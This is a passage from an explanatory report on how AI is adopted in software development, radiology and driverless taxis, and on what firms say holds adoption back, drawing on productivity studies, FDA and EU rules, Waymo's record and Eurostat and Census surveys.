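*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also examines later stages of the work, closer to the customer. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

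| What the study counted | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

These results agree with those of He and colleagues where both studies measured the same thing. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold on GitHub and about 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold at the software company. But pull requests are an intermediate step, and He and colleagues did not measure releases or sales. A low revert rate means developers kept the new code, but customers may not have wanted it.

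Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the shrinking gains with a version of the task model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is only 0.25. Their estimates imply that releases would rise by only about 9% if AI wrote unlimited free code but helped with nothing else. Agents that work alongside programmers raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help to prepare and describe changes for review. The bottleneck is therefore moving towards the later stages as the tools improve.

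The last stage is finding users. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, as did downloads of new Android apps. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

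Demirer, Musolff and Yang take this as evidence that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, even through a better choice of niche products. Their figures leave some room for doubt. If 21% of 40,000 new apps reached ten ratings before, and 14% of 100,000 do now, the number with at least a small audience rose from 8,400 to 14,000. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might be useful without ever appearing in an app store.

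### The experiment that found a slowdown

In an early 2025 experiment by METR, AI made experienced programmers slower. METR recruited 16 developers who knew their open-source projects well and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

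The slowdown finding is now mostly out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers, and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both results are statistically consistent with no effect, but they probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of experiment can no longer measure by how much.

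### When a faster task did mean a faster project

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines and estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to port it. With AI, it took 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and made the model that did the work, so it benefits from a favorable account, but the code is public.

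Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should look in the other, then tested the process on three files. When the full job began, copies of Claude started undoing each other's changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. The work then went too slowly, so Sumner split it among 64 copies running at once. Two other copies reviewed each change. They saw only the code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong.

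Even here, writing the code took less time than the work that followed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents wrote the code in about two days. None of it worked at first, and much of the remaining time went into fixing errors until it passed Bun's existing tests. Those tests contain about a million individual checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could use them to see for themselves whether the new program behaved like the old one.

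Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for mistakes. When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

The port began with a working program, so nobody had to decide what the new one should do. One person could make most of the decisions, and customers did not have to change how they worked. The usual obstacles therefore did little to slow the work. An insurer that wanted to replace its claims software with an exact copy in a newer language might see a similar speed-up. But if it wanted a better way of settling claims, it would have no old version to test against, and its lawyers, managers and claims handlers would all have to agree.

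### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm takes work that does not immediately produce anything to sell. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a month. Ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm around AI, so output falls to 90. Once they finish, the 100 workers make 125. Output per worker dips and then climbs above its starting point, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists call the productivity J-curve. The dip is partly an accounting effect, because the redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but official statistics mostly leave it out of output.

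In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used annual reports to track AI use in large American companies from 2016 to 2025. As firms moved from no adoption to deep adoption, profit margins followed a J-curve, falling at first and then rising, but revenue per employee showed no link with AI use. Only 11% of the firms had built AI deeply into their business by 2025. The study is descriptive, so it can't show that AI caused the higher margins. Profitable firms may find it easier to pay for a large AI project.

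An experiment with 515 startups gives stronger evidence that reorganisation matters. According to Harvard D^3, a research institute, all the startups got the same access to leading models and technical training, while a randomly chosen group also got case studies of how other firms had reorganised around AI. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that this group found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The revenue gains were largest among the most successful tenth of firms, so a typical startup gained much less.

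Startups have little to reorganise, which may be why the gains came quickly. New firms might also spread AI by replacing old ones that are slow to change. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) found that startups built around AI have flatter hierarchies than other startups but comparable valuations. They are also 25% smaller, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026). But valuations reflect what investors expect, so they are weaker evidence of output than sales are.

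### Telling a J-curve from a lasting limit

A J-curve and a lasting limit both produce small gains at first, but their later effects differ. If firms are in the dip of a J-curve, early reorganisers should pull ahead of firms that started later with the same models, and their output should also rise when spending on the redesign ends. Under a lasting limit, gains would level off even in firms that had finished reorganising. In software, one test is whether releases start to catch up with commits.

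The evidence so far conflicts on whether experience or better models drive the gains. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose with their accumulated use of AI, but found no clear extra gain for AI users after three new models came out. By the last release, though, only 36 developers still worked without AI, too few for a reliable comparison. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed people who adopted the coding tool Claude Code at its release. These users' gains shrank and then levelled off under two successive models, but rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 arrived in November 2025, which suggests that the new model, rather than practice, caused the rise.

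Improvements in AI can also produce something like a J-curve without any hidden investment. In the model of Demirer, Horton and colleagues, small improvements may have little effect until they make a longer chain of steps reliable enough to run without checks in between. Firms then reorganize their work all at once. Several years of modest gains could therefore come before a jump, and until the jump they would look much like a lasting limit.

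Flat app usage is more likely to be a lasting limit, because reorganising a software company does not give its customers more time to use apps. But limited time restricts only how much people use apps. Better apps could still make that time more valuable, and software that does a firm's accounts or schedules its lorries can save money without needing anyone's constant attention.

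## Radiology and driverless cars

Many people expected AI to take over the jobs of reading medical scans and driving taxis early. Software has done parts of both jobs well in tests for about ten years, which is long enough to estimate how much of the delay came from law, data and the complexity of the work.

### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's prediction

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on neural networks, thought it obvious that AI would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He has since said that he meant only image analysis, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

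By September 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI, 1,230 of them for radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Yet American hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their number has grown by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, the radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

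The number of radiologist jobs is weak evidence about whether the software works. If AI let each radiologist read twice as many scans and doctors ordered twice as many, employment would stay the same while output doubled. Pay and vacancies are better evidence. A hospital that could safely and legally hand most of its scans to software would have little reason to offer a radiologist $571,000 and keep the post open for two months.

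### Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that was trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays and detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Such results often don't carry over to other hospitals. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on another hospital's scans. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Another hospital may have different scanners, patients or ways of recording diagnoses.

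John Zech and colleagues traced one such failure in 2018. They trained a model to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients. The model could identify an image's source almost perfectly, so it could score well partly by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. Its accuracy score was 0.93 on new images from the same two sources but 0.82 on images from a hospital network in Indiana, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

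Testing at many hospitals would expose such faults before a tool goes on sale. But Works in Progress finds that 38% of the 2024 devices whose makers reported the number of test sites had data from only one hospital.

A tool can also become less useful without making more mistakes per patient. Suppose it catches 90% of people who have a disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a ward where 30% of patients are ill, about four in five of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, only about one in 12 is right, and doctors may start to ignore the alarms.

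Developers make the problem worse by leaving blurred, dark or ambiguous images out of the training data because nobody can label them with confidence. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image. The available data also affects which models get built. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of models but only a minority of scans, partly because there are too few labelled examples of rarer scans.

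Hospitals can check a tool on their own past scans and adjust it, so distribution shift delays adoption more than it limits it. But every hospital has to repeat the work. If a check takes two weeks of a specialist's time, checking 20 tools would take 40 weeks, and the hospital might have to start again when it buys a new scanner.

Few AI medical devices have been tested for whether they make patients healthier. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes such as death or return to hospital. The other devices may well help patients, but hospitals have little evidence for deciding whether to trust them.

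Early tests can be misleading, as they were for software that reads mammograms, the X-rays that screen for breast cancer. The FDA approved the first such software in 1998, after trials in which doctors with the software did better than doctors without it. By 2010, doctors were using this kind of software on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and detected no more cancer.

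Newer software does better. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists who used software from the company Vara found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and did not call back more healthy women. The study was not randomised, because radiologists chose when to use the software, and Vara took part in it. But it measured results in ordinary screening centres, which most developers have not done.

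### Approval, payment and malpractice cover

The FDA treats imaging software differently depending on whether a doctor still reads the scan. Assistive software marks suspicious areas or moves urgent cases up the queue. Its maker usually has to show only that it works as well as a product already on sale, which generally requires no new clinical trial. Mesko counts 1,553 AI devices that took this route and 21 that took the strictest one.

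Autonomous software works without a doctor, so its maker must also prove that it will reject any scan it can't handle. One of the few examples is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. According to Works in Progress, the patient must be an adult not already diagnosed with the disease, and the clinic must supply two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, centred on the middle of the retina. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software has to stop and refer the patient to a specialist.

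The higher standard makes sense because a program with a hidden fault will miss the same kind of tumour in every hospital that uses it, while a tired radiologist may miss just one. This also worries malpractice insurers, who could face thousands of claims at once. Many policies now cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause named "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR gets round the problem by promising to pay for damage caused by the software's errors if the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. A large company can afford such a promise for one narrow test, but it would be far riskier for software that reads every kind of scan.

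American hospitals also have a financial reason to keep radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer people, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. A hospital that let AI read scans alone would lose this income even if the FDA and the insurer agreed.

Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a plan for a model's future updates in advance. This weakens the argument in Works in Progress that makers fall behind the best AI because they need new approval whenever they retrain a model.

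Some hospital managers think the law is the only thing stopping AI from replacing many radiologists. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulators allowed it, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. Katz would let AI read mammograms first and have radiologists check only the abnormal ones. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said its AI is wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 negative results for women not at high risk.

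This would be a good result, since radiologists missed about 8 cancers per 10,000 mammograms in a large study of American screening from 2007 to 2013. But that study included high-risk women. A tool can also miss very few cancers by sending many healthy women for further tests, so we can't tell whether the AI is better than a radiologist without knowing its rate of false alarms.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail told Radiology Business that having AI read images without radiologists would immediately lead to patients' deaths. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, Los Angeles County's head of radiology, called Katz's claim unrealistic. Neither side is impartial, because Katz would save money by replacing radiologists and they would lose work.

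### How much of the job is reading

Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI did all the reading instantly and everything else stayed the same, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients.

A reader of Works in Progress objects that this average is misleading. It includes meals, teaching (which not all radiologists do), and procedures such as guiding a needle or tube into the body, which a separate group of specialists performs. Talking to colleagues took only about 18% of the time. The objection is strong because the people Hinton had in mind read scans for most of the day. If reading takes 70% of such a radiologist's time, removing it would let them handle 3.3 times as many patients.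 The study is also 14 years old, so the right figure for 2026 is unknown.

So far AI has removed much less than that. About 30% of American radiologists used it routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. One of them, Andrew Moriarity, says it makes the job harder because someone has to check every finding and dismiss the false alarms. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist whose company sells software that writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it saves them almost an hour per shift, which would be about a tenth of a ten-hour shift.

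Checking an AI's work is difficult even when the AI is good. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives Knowable Magazine the example of software that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan, while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together could find 99.5%, but only if the radiologist kept looking carefully at scans the software had marked as clear. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a second group without the prompts found 68%. Many in the first group seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the image was normal.

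Meanwhile, doctors are ordering more scans. Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Americans are getting older, and Issue Number One adds that emergency doctors order scans to save time and protect themselves from lawsuits. Faster service also creates demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more with CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60%.

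Rising demand for scans protects radiologists' jobs without limiting output. If AI leads to twice as many useful scans, patients benefit even if no radiologists leave. The benefit is smaller when doctors order scans mainly to avoid lawsuits.

### General models and unsupervised reading

Most of the approved tools look for one condition in one type of scan, so they can't replace a radiologist, who looks for everything, but general models might. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five general models on 50 hard cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly and trainees 45%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, managed 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% two months later. Its lead over the trainees was only about three cases, but a gain of 21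 points in two months suggests that 2025 scores are a poor guide to the performance of the much newer models of late 2026.

Approval is following slowly. In September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray tools built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool helps radiologists find several kinds of abnormality (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Aidoc's software goes further by drafting the report. It received the FDA's breakthrough designation in June (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*), and Harrison.ai's received it in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation speeds up a review but does not permit sales. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI as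 of September, and in August the FDA (2026) was still asking for comments on how to regulate such devices.

Europe has gone further. In September 2026 Vara obtained a European certificate for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist involved. At least one radiologist still reads each of the others, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, though about 97% are normal. If AI reported 60 of every 100 alone and two radiologists read each of the other 40, human readings would fall from 200 to 80.

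Vara says it first had to show that its algorithms would stay accurate as scanners and patients changed, and that people would keep overseeing the system, as the EU AI Act requires. It describes this as a much bigger obstacle than the accuracy of the algorithms themselves. To handle distribution shift, the company built a monitor that tracks each site's equipment and results, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. The Act influenced the product even though its duties for medical devices don't apply yet.

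Even with a certificate, Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt unsupervised reading immediately, because their guidelines don't yet provide for it. But radiologists already use the company's software in more than 60% of Germany's organised screening, so adoption could be quick if the guidelines change.

### From promises to half a million rides a week

Moriarity compares medical AI to early driverless cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars because engineers had to watch the software. Driverless cars have since come to operate without a person at the wheel, but radiology software has barely begun to work without a radiologist.

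| Date | Promise or event |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google's Sergey Brin predicts that ordinary people will use driverless cars within five years |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk predicts full autonomy in about two years |
| August 2016 | Ford promises a ride service with no steering wheels by 2021 |
| April 2019 | Musk predicts more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 |
| October 2020 | Waymo, a sister company of Google, opens driverless rides to the public near Phoenix |
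| August 2023 | California lets Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco |
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise after one of its cars drags a pedestrian |
| November 2025 | Waymo starts taking passengers on freeways |
| June 2026 | Waymo provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week |

Brin's forecast was three years early for one suburban area and much more than three years early for the country as a whole. Waymo's half a million rides a week come to about 71,000 a day, well below 0.1% of the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make daily. Several competitors gave up. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

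### The same cars under different laws

Waymo uses much the same cars and software everywhere, but the rules differ from state to state. This makes it easier to separate the effects of law from those of technology than in radiology, where federal rules cover the whole country.

Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from adding their own rules. Waymo did not open to the public in Austin until March 2025, so for more than seven years the law allowed a service that no company was ready to provide there. Google had successfully demonstrated the technology in Austin in 2015, when a blind man rode alone in one of its cars, nearly ten years before the public service opened.

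Waymo began giving its employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, and the state allowed it to charge the public in August 2023. State permits therefore account for at most about a year and a half of the wait.

The law still keeps driverless taxis out of New York City. Waymo's testing permits there lapsed in March 2026. In January, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial pilots in the rest of the state, but she withdrew the plan a month later. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, labour unions and the taxi industry. After pressure from unions, Massachusetts legislators dropped a clause that would have legalised driverless cars.

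The comparison is imperfect because New York has snow and very crowded streets, which Waymo might have needed another year or two to handle under any law. The ban also prevents Waymo from finding out and from collecting data on the city's streets. The lack of local data could therefore delay the service further after the city lifts the ban.

For now, New York's refusal probably reduces the country's output only slightly. Waymo does not yet have enough cars for every city that would accept them, so a car that can't go to Manhattan can operate in Miami instead. The loss will grow once the other cities have as many cars as they need.

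### The California freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that there were no collisions.

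Waymo already knew about the problem. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had paused freeway rides in May and then filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed work zones. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but the repairs had not worked well enough.

Technical failure and regulation acted together here. The state's order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so it seems to have had its own doubts or feared for its reputation. Its cars still run on ordinary streets, and it still tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), though Paoletto (2026, *California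 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) counts 15 cities in all.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault, and the department has given no date for lifting it. If the repair takes three months and the review another three, technology and regulation will each account for half of the delay. If the first repair fails, nearly all of the delay will be technical.

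### Safe on average, weak in rare situations

Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported that the cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over 25.3 million miles. Waymo helped produce both results, but it can't easily leave crashes out of the insurance count because other people file the claims.

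Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. In another case of distribution shift, a safety record from city streets is also weak evidence of safety on freeways, where speeds are higher and a stopped car is more dangerous.

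The freeway incidents are part of a wider pattern of failures in unusual situations. In 2025 the Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, and the company recalled its software. That December a power cut in San Francisco knocked out the traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road because they all sent requests for help to the company's staff at about the same time.

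Suppose a situation occurs once in a million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it once a century, but a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week would meet it three times a week. The fleet collects examples far faster than any person could, and a correction reaches every car. Until the software is corrected, every car makes the same mistake. Three cars running the same software entered the same closed road in one day, which three human drivers would be unlikely to do.

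A regulator has to weigh such failures against the ordinary crashes that driverless cars avoid. About 39,000 Americans died on the roads in 2024. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles with half the usual death rate, about 2,000 fewer people would die each year. A long ban over a rare fault could therefore cause more deaths than the fault itself. But public trust also matters, and Cruise never again carried paying passengers without a driver after the October 2023 accident.

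### How many years each brake accounts for

A rough estimate can start from the date when someone thought the technology was close or the law first allowed it, and divide up the years that followed.

| Case | Data | Law | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that reports normal mammograms alone in Europe, 2016 to 2026 | 7 years | 3 years | About 0 |
| Driverless taxis in Austin, 2017 to 2025 | 4.5 years | 0 | 3 years |
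| Driverless taxis in New York City, 2017 to 2026, still unavailable | 3.5 years | 2.5 years so far | 3 years |

In 2023, a Swedish trial of 80,000 women found that AI could cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% without missing more cancers. The years before the trial went mostly on collecting images and proving that the software worked, and the three years after it mostly on certification. Part of Vara's work in those three years was guarding against drift, so some of that time should be attributed to data rather than certification.

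For taxis, the years before Waymo opened near Phoenix in 2020 count as a delay from task complexity, because no company could yet offer the public a car that drove itself even on wide, dry streets. The years between that opening and Waymo's openings in the next cities count as a delay from training data, because the cars had to learn about new streets and rarer situations. New York's legal delay starts in June 2024, when Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco, another dense city.

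The estimate of zero years of legal delay in Austin is the most reliable figure, because the permission came first. New York's 2.5 years is an upper limit that assumes the cars could have driven there. The split between data and complexity is little more than a guess, since a car that fails in a construction zone may have been trained on too few of them or may be unable to interpret the cones. Money also matters, since Waymo might have reached Austin years earlier if it had spent more or chosen to go there first.

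The table can't include the whole job of a radiologist, because nobody has automated it and there is no end date. Even without any regulation in 2016, hospitals would have lacked software that could read most scans. If regulators dropped every rule in 2026, AI might take over many routine readings within a few years, but someone would still have to do the procedures and advise other doctors.

Removing one obstacle also would not always save as many years as the table lists for it. If companies had not needed permits, driverless taxis might have reached San Francisco a year earlier, but an accident like Cruise's might then have closed the city to every company for more than a year.

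## What firms say stops them, and what predicts adoption

Hospitals and taxi companies face stricter rules than most firms, and their mistakes can kill people. The best source for comparing the three brakes across the wider economy is surveys in which statistical agencies ask firms why they don't use AI. The answers don't match the brakes exactly. Legal and privacy worries fall mostly under regulation, though a privacy rule can also leave a firm without usable data. Lack of expertise is closest to complexity, because somebody has to fit AI to the firm's work, but a shortage of specialists can also stop a simple project.

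### European firms that considered AI

In 2025 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked firms that had considered AI but did not use it to give one or more reasons. The first column of figures below comes from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the AI Council at BCCI, which advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The second comes from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* and covers firms with 50 to 249 employees.

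| Reason for not using AI | Share of firms that had considered it | Share of all medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 7.5% |
| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 8.0% |
| Missing or poor data | about 44% | 6.5% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | about 43% | 6.4% |
| Cost | about 38% | 5.7% |
| Not useful | 17.8% | 2.1% |

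The three figures marked "about" are estimates. They assume that each reason is as common, relative to lack of expertise, as it is among medium-sized firms. The same method reproduces the four known figures to within four percentage points.

The two columns differ so much because only firms that had considered AI but did not use it gave reasons, and there were few of them. Out of every 1,000 EU firms with ten or more employees, about 200 used AI, 111 had considered it but did not use it, and 689 had never considered it. Of the 111, about 59 cited unclear law and 58 cited privacy, each roughly 6% of all firms. The 7–8% figures that sometimes appear in the press cover only medium-sized firms.

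Eurostat publishes the answers both as a share of all firms and as a share of firms that have considered AI, and summaries often leave out which one they use. The headline figure of 70.3% in Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) covers only firms that have considered AI, but it is easy to misread as a share of all European firms. Shares of all firms can mislead too. Only 3.6% of all Bulgarian firms cite a lack of expertise, compared with 7.8% in the EU, because fewer Bulgarian firms have considered AI. Of those that have, 73% say they lack the expertise.

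Only 2.1% of medium-sized firms call AI useless, and Markeviciute makes a similar mistake in concluding from this that most companies recognise its potential value. Eurostat did not ask most of the other firms about reasons for not using AI, because they either use it already or have never considered it.

The answers barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Privacy concerns rose by about four points, "not useful" fell by three, and lack of expertise stayed at around 70%. The share citing lack of expertise could stay the same even if firms were finding experts, because a firm that solves its problem and starts using AI leaves the group, and another that has just begun to consider AI takes its place.

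Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a separate study of euro-area firms, including those that use AI only sparingly. These firms also cited a lack of skills most often, followed by privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems.

### American firms that say AI does not apply to them

The U.S. Census Bureau added questions about AI to its business survey from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). It asked firms that did not plan to use AI in the next six months why they did not. These firms made up 56.2% of American firms and included many that had never considered AI. Their answers were very different from the European ones.

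In *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*, Smith reports results for North Carolina, which closely tracks the country as a whole. About 63% of firms with no plans to use AI said it did not apply to their business. Roughly 22% cited a lack of knowledge about AI, and the same share cited privacy or security. Only 7% cited cost, and 6% cited a lack of skilled workers.

These figures can't establish that privacy law is a heavier burden in Europe. The 53% for the EU and 22% for North Carolina are shares of only some firms. Among all firms, about 6% in the EU and 12% in North Carolina cite privacy worries as an obstacle. Even this comparison is rough, since the American answer includes security and the American survey includes the smallest firms.

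"Not applicable" could mean that AI has nothing to offer a firm, that the owner doesn't know what it can do, or that the firm's work is too complex for it. For example, suppose a roofing company's four workers work a total of 160 hours a week, ten of which go on quotes and invoices. AI can't lay tiles, but it could help with the paperwork. If it halved the time spent on that, the company would save about 3% of its working hours. An owner who answered "not applicable" would be overlooking this saving, but it is a small one.

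If robots could lay tiles, AI would apply to most of the company's work. So task complexity, or the shortage of training data for robots, holds back at least some of the firms that gave this answer. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* fits this explanation, since it shows the lowest use in industries with a lot of physical work, such as agriculture, transport and construction.

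Some firms that say AI doesn't apply to them are probably also unaware of its uses. Almost every business has something to write, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 85% of the American firms whose staff use generative AI use it for writing or editing. Some owners may not know that they already have AI. A shop that relies on automatic transcription, for example, could easily tell the Census Bureau that AI doesn't apply to it. The Bureau asks one general question about AI, while Eurostat lists eight technologies, and firms report more use when the questions are more detailed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*.

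Nobody has measured how the 63% divides between these explanations. The European figures suggest that firms that have looked into AI rarely call it useless, but firms with an obvious use for AI are also more likely to look into it. Only about one in ten of the American firms that received the survey answered it, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Which obstacles go with low adoption

Besides asking firms for their reasons, researchers can compare obstacles by checking whether industries that report an obstacle more often use less AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did this for 24 industries in 15 EU countries, using Eurostat's surveys from 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

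Cette and colleagues control for whatever is common to a country, an industry or a year. For example, if Danish builders use more AI than one would expect from the usual levels in Denmark and in construction, the researchers test whether those builders also have better training, fewer obstacles or different rules than one would expect. Their main measure of AI use is the share of firms that use at least three kinds of AI, such as text analysis and image recognition.

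The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values are spread. A coefficient of 0.20 means that when training is one standard deviation higher, AI use is 0.20 standard deviations higher, all else equal.

| What goes with AI use | 2021–2025 | 2025 only |
|---|---|---|
| Computer training and expertise | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| Organisational capital (mostly managers' skills) | +0.18 | +0.47 |
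| Obstacles that firms report | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Regulation of supplier industries | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Strict dismissal rules, in industries with high staff turnover | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| Regulation of digital markets, in digital industries | −0.79 | −2.76 |

The last two coefficients are so large partly because of how Cette and colleagues measured them. They multiplied a measure of each country's rules by a feature of each industry, such as its staff turnover. Most of the variation in the resulting number comes from differences between whole countries or whole industries, which the method removes. A change of a full standard deviation is therefore far larger than the differences the study compares. The result for digital markets is the least certain. Countries' rules differed little, so a few unusual cases could produce it, and Cette and colleagues call it only indicative.

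None of these rules is specifically about AI. The rules on supplier industries cover energy, transport, communications, retail and business services such as law and accounting. They can raise the price of what other firms need to use AI, or weaken the competition that would push those firms to adopt it. Strict dismissal rules make it more expensive to reorganise a workforce around a new technology. Cette and colleagues measured the supplier and digital-market rules as they stood in 2018, before the EU had the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act. Their results are therefore evidence that general business regulation can slow AI adoption, but not that the newer laws do.

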